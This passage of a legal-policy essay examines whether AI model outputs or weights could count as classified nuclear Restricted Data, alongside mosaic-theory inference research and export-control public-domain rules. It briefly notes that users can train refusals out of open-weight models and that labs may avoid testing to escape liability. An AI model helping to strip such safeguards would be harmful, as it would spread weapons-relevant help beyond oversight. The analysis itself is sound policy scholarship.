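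A model also makes scarce expertise easier to get. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done the Livermore project, since these three were in the top quarter of new American physics PhDs. Wellerstein doubted that even they had enough of the necessary skills, and thought that more experienced physicists who knew some engineering and chemistry might have done better. A frontier model has been trained on all of those subjects. Dobson and Selden said that coming up with the right questions was a major part of their problem. Models have begun to help with that too, and the one that produced the 3SUM proof arrived at the problem on its own.

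Checking the answer is still difficult wherever the evidence is secret. According to Wellerstein, the United States and the Soviet Union trusted their weapon designs because they had calibrated their equations against thousands of nuclear tests. A model trained on public material has no more access to those results than Phillips had. Its user may be in a worse position than Phillips, who at least understood his own calculations. Someone who asks a model for a design may be unable to find even the errors that DeVolpi and colleagues caught. This limit largely disappears in cryptography.

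A gap also remains between a design and a device, and for nuclear weapons it is very large. The Livermore project left out nuclear material production, engineering and manufacturing. One of its appendices gave a typical estimate of $60 million, in 1960s dollars, for a plant to produce the material, plus about $10 million a year to run it with several hundred staff. The National Security Archive still considers access to such material the most significant barrier to proliferation.

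Building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by working alongside others who have it. Frank told his audiences that stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer. A model may make understanding somewhat easier to transfer because, unlike blueprints, it can answer a builder's questions as they arise, but it can't supply plutonium. Turning a method for breaking a cipher into a working tool involves no comparable obstacle, because it mostly means writing software, which models do well.

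Human discretion was a further safeguard in several of these cases. Dyson withdrew Phillips's student paper, Phillips refused to give it to Pakistan, and Gorman kept his maps private. Each was an identifiable person who could see what the work was for and who might want it. A model may give the same answer to thousands of people without anyone at the developer reading it. Developers try to train similar caution into their models, but users can train it out of models with open weights.

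## The born-secret rule and whether it covers a model's output

If a language model gave someone a bomb design like the Livermore physicists', the US government would probably turn to the Atomic Energy Act, the law that made the physicists' work secret. It is hard to predict how a court would respond. According to Quist, the government has sued only one private party for refusing to keep Restricted Data secret, and it dropped that case in 1979 before any appeals court had ruled.

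### What the Act controls and punishes

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and replaced it in 1954. An early draft would have controlled nuclear technology and left basic nuclear science free. Quist explains that Congress could not find a workable way to separate the two, so the final version covered nearly everything. The present Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" three subjects: atomic weapons (how to design, make or use them), the making of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is for data that officials have declassified or removed from the category. The definition does not require data to be dangerous. Read literally, it would cover a schoolchild's diagram of a nuclear power station, so the Act depends on officials to release harmless information.

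Under the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* and the section after it, officials must declassify data if they find that it could be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The 1946 Act was stricter and allowed publication only if it would not harm security at all. The Departments of Energy and Defense can also agree to move information about the military use of weapons into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. This category includes some sensitive design information, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”* reports. In 2011 the Energy Secretary asked Congress for the power to move such information back to Restricted Data, and Congress granted it in 2013.

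The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* makes it a crime to pass on Restricted Data in certain circumstances, and the Code's next section covers people who acquire it. Another section, *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, adds a lesser offence for people who have worked for the government.

| Act | Who can commit the offence | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison or a $100,000 fine |
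| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use the data in either of those ways | Ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison or a $100,000 fine |
| Communicating Restricted Data to an unauthorized person | Present and former federal employees, service members, contractors and licensees, and the staff of those contractors and licensees | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data is Restricted Data | $12,500 fine |

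Under section 2280 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who is about to violate the Act or a regulation made under it. The Act restricts what people do with Restricted Data after they work it out, but Quist notes that it does not forbid them to work it out.

### Private research that became secret

For decades the government could usually restrict nuclear research and publication just by asking. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of the physicist Hans Bethe's article about the hydrogen bomb. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop their private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and they did.

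Quist also mentions a private company whose research on controlled fusion raised questions about Restricted Data in the late 1960s and early 1970s. He doesn't name it, but the description fits KMS Fusion of Ann Arbor, Michigan, which was trying to produce energy by firing lasers at pellets of hydrogen fuel. Hydrogen is not special nuclear material, so the energy part of the definition did not cover this work. Any claim to control it had to rest on the weapons part, since some of the same physics applies to hydrogen bombs. A company can therefore produce Restricted Data while doing research for peaceful purposes.

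The clearest example is SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a method of enriching uranium. On June 26, 2001, the Secretary of Energy determined that certain privately generated information about the process was Restricted Data. This was the first such decision under regulations the Department of Energy issued in 1998.

The current version of those regulations, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), is usually cited as 10 CFR Part 1045. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and they must do it in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but the notice need not give details.

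This procedure is odd if the information was born secret, because the Secretary should then have nothing to decide. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* (2013) keeps the older wording, under which the department "may classify RD [Restricted Data] which is privately generated". Under that wording, the information is Restricted Data before anyone has classified it. Quist thought the Act let officials declassify Restricted Data but not add information to the category, and he criticised a passage in the 1998 rules that implied they could.

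Part 1045 partly resolves this by presuming that new information that fits the definition is classified until the department's Director of Classification has assessed it. The Director can classify it only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk. The Director must consider how widely known the information is, whether it would help a country or a terrorist group to build a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. If there is significant doubt, it is not classified.

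The rules are less clear about private information that is waiting for the Secretary's decision. The presumption suggests that it is already secret, while the SILEX procedure suggests that somebody has to act before it becomes secret. An AI lab that found an alarming nuclear answer in its logs would be in this position. The lab would be safest assuming that the answer was secret, because anyone who generates or possesses material that may contain Restricted Data must get the department to review it before making it public.

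These regulations may not last. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set Part 1045 to expire in July 2031 unless the department extended it. The department withdrew that rule on July 9 after objections, but an identical proposal was still pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). Expiry would leave the Act in force but remove two of the main protections for people who produce Restricted Data privately: the requirement for the Secretary's written decision and the instruction to resolve doubts in favour of openness.

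### The Progressive

*The Progressive* was a left-leaning political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer, for an article on government secrecy about nuclear weapons. Morland had been an air force pilot and had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. He spent six months reading, interviewing Department of Energy officials, and visiting museums and weapons factories, then wrote a description of how he thought a hydrogen bomb worked.

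According to DeVolpi and colleagues, whom the magazine had asked to review the draft, another reviewer gave his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who urged the editors not to print it and then sent it to the department. The editors later submitted their final version themselves and asked officials to check its accuracy, but the officials replied that it contained secrets. The government sued on March 8, 1979, and the next day Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication.

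The government made three claims about the article: some of its content had never been published; other parts were public, but the article combined "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another"; and anything Morland had worked out himself was also secret. In an earlier brief, quoted in the New York Law Journal, the government argued that his original work would still be Restricted Data because Congress had wanted such information "classified at birth", so that officials could assess it before it spread. The second claim covers aggregation and the third covers derivation, so together they would cover almost any rederived secret.

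The magazine replied that the information was available to anyone who looked for it, and that the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press ruled out an order against publication. Courts call such an order a prior restraint, and they presume it unconstitutional because it stops people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards.

Experts disagreed about how much Morland had revealed. Bethe, whose own article the Commission had cut in 1950, told the court that the design concepts were not in the public literature and that he did not believe outside scientists knew them. Some of the ideas were new to DeVolpi and colleagues, but they thought any competent physicist who tried could probably deduce them. They also thought a country starting from the article would still need a development programme costing billions of dollars.

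In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin sided with the government. Judge Warren said the article contained ideas he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in choosing relevant facts, asking the right questions and making good guesses. As an example of such skill, he cited the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

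Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb needs a large industry and many talented scientists. He thought it might help a medium-sized country move faster, as "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". French physicists working on chain reactions in the 1930s had overlooked a point that later seemed elementary, and nobody noticed for about a year. Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war. He granted a preliminary injunction on March 26.

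The order lasted about six months. Other newspapers then published the secret information, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The best-known publication was a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, in the *Madison Press Connection*. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November.

The case is a weak precedent. To grant a preliminary injunction, Warren had to find only that the government was reasonably likely to win, and no other court has to follow his decision. He expected the Supreme Court to take up the question, but the case ended before it could. The case does show that officials were willing to apply the Act to a writer who used no classified documents, and that they could persuade a judge to agree.

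### Whether a model's answer is Restricted Data

Zhang and Henderson argue that the government could use the Act in the same way against AI developers. They think a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the answer from public sources, and that there is a high chance of liability. That seems too confident, because several conditions would have to be met and each is open to challenge. The output would have to fit the definition of Restricted Data and not already be declassified. A person would have to communicate it with the required knowledge or intent, and any restraint would have to be consistent with the First Amendment.

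The definition of Restricted Data is the easiest requirement to satisfy. It includes data about the design of atomic weapons, so a bomb design qualifies whether the model recalled, aggregated or derived it. Part 1045 also allows classification by association, in which unclassified facts become classified when someone combines them in a particular way. But the Act covers only nuclear subjects, so the drug-discovery model that proposed nerve agents produced no Restricted Data, and neither would a model that broke a military cipher.

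A model's answer may also be wrong, and the Act is unclear about whether it covers wrong answers. A flawed bomb design is still "data concerning" design in the ordinary sense. However, Part 1045 defines information as "facts, data, or knowledge", and information must pose a risk to be classified, which a useless design would hardly do. A developer can't settle the matter by asking an official whether the design would work. Part 1045 forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature, because confirmation could do more damage than the original publication.

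Establishing that nobody has already declassified the information is harder. The Act exempts only data that officials have released, so publishing information without authorization does not automatically declassify it. A model could therefore repeat a sentence from a public website and still produce Restricted Data. Officials might have trouble defending that result in court. They must consider whether new information is so widely known that classifying it would make the whole system look foolish. They also cannot classify new information in a previously declassified area if it is already widespread in the open literature.

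For many nuclear questions, a developer can make an educated guess about whether the answer is classified. Part 1045 lists subjects that are generally unclassified, including basic physics, civilian reactors and general descriptions of how factories produce nuclear material. Detailed weapon designs and the details of critical production steps are generally secret. Most of what a student might ask a model about is clearly unclassified. For borderline questions, a developer would need the department's classification guides, which list exactly what is secret, but only people with an official need to know can see them.

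The definition of Restricted Data excludes data that officials have removed from the category, including Formerly Restricted Data. A model's answer that matched Formerly Restricted Data would apparently not be Restricted Data, although the government's copy would still be classified. The penalties for communicating Restricted Data would then not apply, and prosecutors would need another law. Some of this information concerns weapon design, so the gap could matter for the answers that would worry officials most.

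### Who communicated it, and what they knew

A model can't be a defendant, so the government would have to charge the developer or the user. The Act punishes "whoever" communicates Restricted Data, and Part 1045 defines a person as an individual, company, institution, government body or similar entity.

The developer of a closed model runs the computers that generate and send the answer, so a court could reasonably find that the developer transmitted it. The Act also requires the person to have had "possession of, access to, control over" the information, or to have been entrusted with it. If the model reproduced a leaked document from its training data, the developer probably already had the information. If the model derived the answer, the information may not have existed until the model wrote it, a few seconds before the user read it. The born-secret doctrine would still cover it, but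 it is hard to argue that the developer had control over something that no one there knew existed.

A user who only reads the answer has not communicated it to anyone, and the offence of acquiring Restricted Data requires an intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A user who was merely curious would therefore commit no crime under these sections. Someone who posted the answer online would be in much the same position as Morland. If a person ran an open-weight model on their own computer and told nobody, the only communication the government could point to would be the developer's release of the weights.

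Zhang and Henderson's argument is weakest on the developer's knowledge. They suggest that Warren largely inferred the magazine's "reason to believe" from the danger of the information itself. A court could draw the same inference about an AI developer, especially one that had publicly predicted the danger. They quote an October 2024 statement in which Anthropic said it believed frontier models were substantially closer to posing real risks in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

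But the editors of *The Progressive* had read every word of the article, and the government had told them that it contained secrets, whereas a developer usually doesn't know what its model's output to any one of its millions of users contains. The Act also requires reason to believe that someone "will" use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and a general warning about future models doesn't establish that about a particular answer. In a criminal trial, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the developer had such reason, a much higher standard than Warren applied.

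The argument becomes much stronger once a developer has specific knowledge. If a lab's own tests showed that its model reliably produced a credible weapon design, or the Department of Energy told the lab so, and the lab left the model unchanged, it could no longer claim ignorance. This gives labs a bad incentive to avoid testing, because a lab that never tests its models has less reason to believe they can produce such designs. Testing with government experts reduces the problem, since officials then share the knowledge and can say what needs fixing.

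The lesser offence in the Act carries only a small fine, but it may still matter to AI labs because it covers present and former contractors of any US agency, and their employees, and does not require them to expect harm. They must "knowingly" communicate data that they know, or have reason to believe, is Restricted Data. A lab that had sold the government an ordinary office assistant would seem to be covered, although a court might limit the offence to people who learned secrets through their government work. It is also hard to show that a lab communicated the data knowingly when nobody there has seen the model's answer.

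The government could avoid some of these problems by seeking an injunction. It could argue that a lab was about to break the requirement for review before public release, a rule that applies regardless of intent. It would still have to convince a judge that the material might contain Restricted Data and that the First Amendment allowed the order.

### Whether the First Amendment protects the answer

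Courts have not settled whether a model's output is protected speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a language model, as it does text written with other tools. They do not think a model has speech rights of its own.

That distinction is clearest when a person plans to publish the text. If Morland had used a model to draft his article, an order against the article would have restrained his speech just as much. A private answer to a question is a harder case, because the user has only asked the question and the developer did not choose the words of the answer. But the user still wants to read it, and Warren acknowledged that his injunction would infringe the public's right "to know and to be informed". A court could therefore find that blocking an answer restricts a reader's rights, even if it could not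 identify a speaker.

If the First Amendment does apply, the government would face a demanding test. Mark and Scher call a scheme for classifying AI research a classic prior restraint, which is lawful only if the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A ban on certain nuclear answers would probably meet the same objection. Warren thought the government had met a test of this kind for blocking Morland's article, but his own findings make that doubtful. He concluded only that the article might help a country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, after a large industrial effort. That harm would be irreparable, but it was neither direct nor immediate. The government would have a better case against a model that answered follow-up questions and corrected a builder's mistakes than it had against a magazine article.

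The order would also be difficult to write. Warren was ruling on a finished article, so the government could mark the passages it objected to. A model can express the same idea in many ways, so an order would have to describe the information the model must not reveal. If the description were precise, it might reveal that information, and the order might have to be secret. A vague description would lead the developer to block a great deal of lawful physics.

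Punishing a developer afterwards would not be a prior restraint, so the presumption against such restraints would not apply. The First Amendment would still limit the punishment if the output was speech. In both situations, the developer's best defence might be the ordinary one that it did not know.

### When the weights themselves could be secret

Zhang and Henderson suggest that an open model's weights, as well as its outputs, could be born secret if the weights contain nuclear information that the public can retrieve. They think the restriction might apply to the whole model or only to the weights responsible for the information. With a closed model, the developer may be able to stop the information from getting out, in which case only the outputs would be secret.

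The Act is broad enough to support part of this argument. It covers any document, instrument or information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data, and Part 1045 treats electronic data as classified if it "contains or reveals" classified information. If the training data included a leaked weapons document and the model could reproduce it on request, the model's weights would contain the secret in machine-readable form, comparable to an encrypted copy of the document.

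The argument is much weaker when a secret is nowhere in a model's weights but the model may be able to derive it from its knowledge of physics and ability to calculate. The three Livermore physicists had that ability before they had designed anything, and nobody would say that their brains already contained Restricted Data. If the Act covered everything capable of deriving a secret, it would cover a competent reader in a good physics library. The word "reveals" is broader than "contains", but it still suggests that the information is already present.

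Aggregation falls between the two. If the weights hold all the necessary facts and the model combines them whenever someone asks a simple question, the result is close to a stored secret. If the user has to supply missing facts, search the web and correct the model's errors, much of the information comes from outside the weights. A court would need to decide how much help a user can give before the model no longer counts as containing the secret. The Act sets no threshold, and Zhang and Henderson want the government to set one.

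Their theory would also cause trouble for the developer long before release. If the weights became Restricted Data during training, the lab's employees would be handling secrets without clearances. The government seems very unlikely to require clearances for work on every model that knows some nuclear physics. A written decision by the Secretary about a particular model, as with SILEX, would be far more workable.

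If the government acted, it would have good reasons to do so before release. A planned release is a deliberate communication to everyone, including foreign nations, and it gives officials a clear moment to require a review. The First Amendment may also be less of an obstacle. Mark and Scher think it probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a district court treated an encryption program as speech. On their reading, the appeals court later excluded object code, which instructs a machine, from that protection. The case left no binding precedent, so their view is a prediction about unsettled law.

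An injunction would achieve little after a model's weights are released, because thousands of people may have copied them before a judge can hear the case. The order against *The Progressive* became pointless when newspapers printed the information. Prosecution would remain possible for ten years under the U.S. Code, but the government would need to prove what the developer knew on the day of release. If users later retrained the model on texts about nuclear technology, they might have added the secret themselves.

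### Whether the Act displaces state AI laws

States have also tried to regulate dangerous model outputs. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of large models liable for certain catastrophes, including mass casualties from nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already prevent states from regulating model outputs that contain nuclear information. Under a doctrine called field preemption, federal law can displace state law on a subject it regulates thoroughly enough, even if Congress never says so. They add that the Act has no savings clause, a provision that preserves other laws.

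That last claim is at least incomplete. Section 2279 of the U.S. Code provides that the Act's criminal sections on Restricted Data "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws", which looks very much like a savings clause for those sections. It does not mention the states, so it may have been meant only for other federal laws, such as those against espionage. It also does not apply to the sections on classifying and declassifying information, so Zhang and Henderson could still be right about a state that tried to decide for itself which nuclear facts were secret.

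SB 1047, by contrast, would have addressed the harm that followed from a model's help, and a state can hold a company responsible for deaths without deciding whether the information was classified. Even if a court found a conflict, the bill's provisions on chemical and biological weapons would survive, because the Act concerns nuclear matters. A direct conflict is more likely where a state requires developers to publish their safety tests. If a test report contained Restricted Data, the developer could not lawfully publish that part, even if the state required it.

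## Whether public information stays public once it is combined

When the government sued *The Progressive*, it argued that a combination of public facts could be secret. The Atomic Energy Act partly supports that argument, but only for nuclear subjects. If a model combined public facts about a radar, a missile or a power grid, officials would have to rely on ordinary classification or export control, and the two treat combinations differently.

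### Classification by compilation

Officials can classify a compilation even if every item in it is unclassified. Section 1.7(e) of Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows this only if the compilation reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal.

Gathering documents in one place is therefore not enough to justify classifying them. In the bridge example, one document gives 420 metres and another gives 380, but neither reveals the total, so an official could classify a file that held both if disclosing the total would damage national security. A folder of fifty photographs of the bridge would not qualify merely because someone had collected them. If a third public document outside the file gave the total, the file would still fit the wording of section 1.7(e), but the official would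 struggle to explain what damage its disclosure could do.

Outside nuclear matters, someone also has to decide to classify a new combination of information before it becomes secret. *Classification*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), lets staff classify a compilation when existing guidance already covers it. If the combination reveals something new, they must refer it to an official with the authority to classify.

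The usual standards for classification include the ownership condition, so the rule does not bind a private lab with no government tie. An official could probably have classified Sean Gorman's map of fibre-optic cables if a government contractor had drawn it, but not as part of a student's dissertation. If a lab sent its model's answer to an agency, the agency might classify its own copy, but that would not obviously give the government control of the lab's copy.

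The rule does apply when government staff use a model for their work. In March 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) reminded agencies that Obama's order still governs classified information in AI systems, and that staff may not enter such information into a system connected to the internet. The notice does not address an employee who enters only unclassified documents and gets back a combination that an official would have classified. The compilation rule would cover that answer, but the employee would first have to recognize the problem.

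China's revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, which took effect in May 2024, addresses the combining of data more directly. Article 36 requires the secrecy authorities to guard against leaks that arise when people aggregate or link data. State bodies and other organisations that handle state secrets must also tighten their control of data that become a state secret once aggregated or linked. These organisations have a continuing duty to manage the risk, whereas American officials may classify a compilation that comes to their attention.

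The Chinese law also has no equivalent of the ownership condition. It defines a state secret as a matter of national security or national interest that the authorities have designated through a legal procedure, and it requires companies and citizens to protect it. Gorman's position would have been much weaker in China. However, the duty in Article 36 falls on organisations that already handle secrets, and the article sets no threshold at which combined public data become a secret. A private Chinese lab would have little idea what the threshold was until an official set it.

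### The mosaic argument

Classification by compilation makes a collection of information secret even though its parts stay public. American agencies also argue that they should withhold a harmless part because an adversary could combine it with other information to work out a secret. Lawyers call this the mosaic argument. It comes up mostly under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. Agencies can refuse requests on several grounds. The best known is that the information is properly classified, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* explains.

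It is reasonable to worry that combining public information can reveal what was meant to stay secret. *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* (Rollings and Oard, 2025) gives the example of a 1987 message to Colin Powell, which the government released twice with different passages blacked out. One version showed that officials had discussed restructuring Egypt's debt. The other hid the references to Egypt but left in a question about whether the American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear-powered. A newspaper had reported a couple of years earlier that Egypt had let a nuclear-powered American ship through the Suez Canal for the first time. Together, the three sources suggest that the United States was considering debt relief in return for passage through the canal.

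The leading case is *CIA v. Sims*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1985. The requesters wanted to know which institutions and researchers had taken part in MKULTRA, the CIA's secret research programme on controlling human behaviour. The CIA had a legal duty to protect its intelligence sources, and the Court agreed that the researchers counted as sources. It also let the agency withhold the names of institutions, because someone who knew the field could often identify a researcher from the institution. The justices thought that judges, who see only fragments, should defer to intelligence officials about what a fragment might reveal.

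Agencies relied on the argument more heavily after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2002 a federal appeals court rejected similar reasoning when the government wanted to close deportation hearings to the press, because the judges thought the government could use it to close any hearing. In 2003 another federal appeals court, in Washington, let the Justice Department withhold the names of people it had detained in its investigation of the attacks, partly because a full list might show terrorists how the investigation was going.

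David Pozen, now a law professor at Columbia, developed that objection in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He accepted that adversaries piece information together, but objected that agencies applied the idea in ways nobody could disprove. An agency can claim that any fact might reveal a secret when combined with others, then refuse to explain how because the explanation would be secret too. A judge who defers on both points has nothing left to examine, so the agency can withhold whatever it likes. Pozen wanted courts to examine these claims more closely rather than abandon the theory.

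AI models make the mosaic argument more believable, because an adversary no longer needs a team of analysts to compare thousands of released pages. The models could also make the argument easier to test.

### Computing which releases give a secret away

Rollings and Oard, of the University of Maryland, tried to measure whether withholding a particular item would stop a computer from inferring a secret. They used film awards and other facts from Wikipedia as stand-ins. Suppose the secret is that Jack Lemmon won a best actor award. If the public already knows he was the lead actor in *The Apartment*, revealing that the film won the award for best lead actor gives the secret away.

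The researchers took 4,000 questions from HotpotQA, a public test in which answering a question usually means joining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with ten paragraphs. The researchers treated nine as already public and one, which contained some of the necessary facts, as awaiting release. They then deleted the sentences of that paragraph one at a time and checked whether each of four systems could still answer. Two were the language models GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and the other two were programs built for this kind of question.

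| System | Secrets inferred with nothing withheld | Withholding one sentence prevented the inference | No single sentence prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Retriever, a specialised program | 2,722 | 639 | 2,083 |
| GPT-4o, with its best prompt | 2,370 | 990 | 1,380 |
| Llama 3 70B, with its best prompt | 1,935 | 1,032 | 903 |
| An older specialised program | 1,697 | 261 | 1,436 |

Withholding one sentence protected fewer than a quarter of the secrets that Beam Retriever could infer. The figures for the language models are harder to interpret, because both had trained extensively on Wikipedia and may have recalled some answers. In other cases, the nine public paragraphs were enough to infer the secret, or either of two sentences in the tenth would have been.

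A deletion that defeated one system often failed against another. Of the methods tested for choosing what to withhold from Beam Retriever, removing the sentences that GPT-4o needed worked best, but it succeeded in only 45% of the cases where some deletion would have. Removing a sentence that contained the answer, which a human censor might try first, worked in 34%. When asked which sentence to withhold, the language models did about as well as random guessing. These results are discouraging because an agency can't know which system an adversary will use.

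Rollings and Oard repeated the exercise with facts stored as links between named people and things, which avoids most of the recall problem. Of 150 randomly chosen secrets, all three programs they tested could infer 21 from the public facts alone, and none could infer another 46 even after the proposed release. For 35 more, withholding a single fact did not help against any program. For the remaining 48, about a third, withholding one fact made the inference harder for at least one program. That number rose to 72 when the researchers chose secrets that clustered around the same people and subjects, as real ones probably do.

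An agency could support a mosaic claim with a test like this by running a model on the public record with and without the disputed document, then showing a judge in private whether the document helped the model infer the secret. This would answer part of Pozen's objection, because the test could show that the claim was wrong. If the model inferred the secret without the document, withholding the document would protect little. If the model failed even with the document, the agency's fear would look weaker, though a better model might succeed next year. The systems in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and current models are much better at combining facts. The agency would also have to say which secret it was protecting, which agencies making mosaic claims have preferred to leave vague.

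Even a successful mosaic claim only lets the government withhold its own records. It gives officials no power over a lab whose model works out the same information from documents already released.

### Two definitions of public

Export controls can apply to a private lab because they depend on what the information is needed for, regardless of who owns it. Both sets of American export rules exclude information that is already public, but they define "public" differently.

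Under the EAR, the rules for items with both civilian and military uses, unclassified information counts as published if it has been available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. The eCFR's *Published* gives examples, including libraries, open conferences and websites that anyone can visit. The ITAR, the rules for defence articles, are narrower and require the information to be published and generally accessible through one of eight channels, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020) lists in full. The channels include bookstores, public libraries, patents and any release that the responsible government agency has approved, but not the internet.

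| | EAR: "published" | ITAR: "public domain" |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | A list of examples | A list of eight |
| Open website | Counts | Not listed, and its status is disputed |
| Open conference | Counts anywhere | Counts if it is in the United States |
| Manuscript sent to a journal | Counts if the author intends the information to become public | Not listed |
| Public material that stays controlled | Some encryption software, and some files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun | No equivalent in the definition |

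A hobbyist's web page about a component could therefore be public under one test and not under the other. The lab can't choose the easier test, because if the component is a defence article, the ITAR apply and the web page may not count as public, even though anyone can read it. Not all universities take this strict view, and the University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* includes open websites in its summary of the rule. A developer that trained a model on the open web still can't assume that all its training data is in the ITAR's public domain.

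Both sets also protect fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research Overview* reproduces the two versions. The EAR exclude information that results from such research if the researchers intend to publish it, whether they work at a university or a company. The ITAR protect only research at accredited American institutions of higher learning that have not accepted restrictions on publishing the results, so they would not cover an AI company studying its own model. An ordinary user's conversation with a model would rarely qualify under either version, because nobody intends to publish the answer.

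### A law firm's talk on export control

Stagg, P.C., a New York export-control law firm, wanted to use real technical data as examples in conference talks and in free guides on its website. All the data were available in bookstores and libraries, but the firm said the government had never authorised their release. The firm also planned to "aggregate and modify" them. Foreigners might attend the talks or read the guides, and if the data had lost their exclusion from export controls, letting a foreigner see them without a licence would be an illegal export. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

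Two statements by the State Department worried the firm. In 2013 the department wrote that anyone who combines public data to apply them to a defence article will usually either draw on proprietary information or end up with a data set that is no longer public. The department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed a definition under which technical data would not be in the public domain if someone had made them public without authorization. The department added that the authorization requirement was not new. It received more than 12,000 comments and never adopted the definition.

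The firm sued in October 2015, and Judge Shira Scheindlin denied it an injunction in January 2016. The firm would not say which data it meant to use, so she assumed the worst, such as leaked data on a highly sensitive defence system. She also thought the injunction would let anyone publish technical data they had generated privately, with very serious effects on national security. When the firm appealed, the government's lawyers declined to rule out prosecuting people for republishing material that had become public without approval. The appeals court upheld Scheindlin's decision.

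Judge Katherine Polk Failla took over the case and ruled for the government in *Stagg P.C. v. US Department of State et al* (S.D.N.Y. 2019), but she rejected much of its reading of the rules. She wrote that data do not leave the public domain solely because they became public without authorization, or solely because someone has aggregated or modified them. She accepted the government's view that the list of eight channels is complete. She also thought that a library could exist online, but that the internet as a whole is not a library.

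In December 2020 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed with Judge Failla about authorization and aggregation. It wrote that public information does not lose its status "simply because it is presented together with other information" that is also public. The judges therefore saw no real threat of prosecution, which meant there was no case to decide. They vacated Failla's judgment and ordered the case dismissed. They did not rule on whether the licensing system is constitutional. They also did not decide which websites count as public sources, because the firm's complaint had mentioned only bookstores and libraries.

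The firm got most of the legal interpretation it wanted, but the opinion leaves two large gaps. The first is between two clear cases. Changing a typeface or cutting superfluous text doesn't affect the exclusion, while changing the technical content of data about a defence article produces new data that clearly need a licence. The second gap is in a footnote. The government maintained that aggregation creates controlled data when someone with the necessary expertise does it to apply the result to a defence article. The court did not decide whether that was right, because the firm only wanted to teach people about the rules.

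### Whether a model's synthesis is new information

The Law Reform Institute argues in Just Security that a model's answer can fall outside both exclusions even when the model learned everything from public sources. Its reasons are that a model can produce a synthesis that nobody has published, that some of its training data may not have come through the right channels, and that a reply to one user is not a publication.

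The last reason is true but proves little. The exclusions apply to information, so a fact found in every library stays excluded even when a model repeats it privately to one person. The channel matters mainly under the ITAR, where the status of information on websites is in doubt. The argument therefore depends mostly on synthesis, and the *Stagg* ruling supports the institute only in part on that point.

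Suppose the ITAR controlled information like the length of the bridge. A model that quotes the 420 metres and the 380 metres side by side has done what the firm wanted to do, and the exclusion still applies. A model that calculates the length from the speed of a train has produced a figure that no source contains, and the appeals court's comments on changed technical content suggest that this figure would need a licence. The hard case is a model that adds 420 to 380 and answers "800 metres". No document gives that number, but the two together imply it. The government could call it a new data set, and a defendant could reply that a reader with both documents already has it.

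The government's two conditions assume that one person has both the purpose and the expertise, so they do not settle the matter. A user who wants to build a defence article may know very little and get the expertise from a model that has no information about that purpose. A court could combine the user's purpose with the model's expertise, or it could find that neither the user nor the model met the test. If it combined them, much of the aggregation that capable models do for users working on defence articles would lose the exclusion.

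The exclusion matters only for answers specific enough to count as technical data, and many syntheses would not be. The eCFR's *Technical data* covers information "required for" the design, production or use of a defence article. A general explanation of how radar works does not meet that definition.

Scholars have an obvious objection to the broad version of the institute's claim. Review articles and good textbooks combine scattered findings into accounts that nobody has published before. If a new form were enough to remove the exclusion, someone surveying published work on jet engines could need a licence to show the draft to a foreign colleague.

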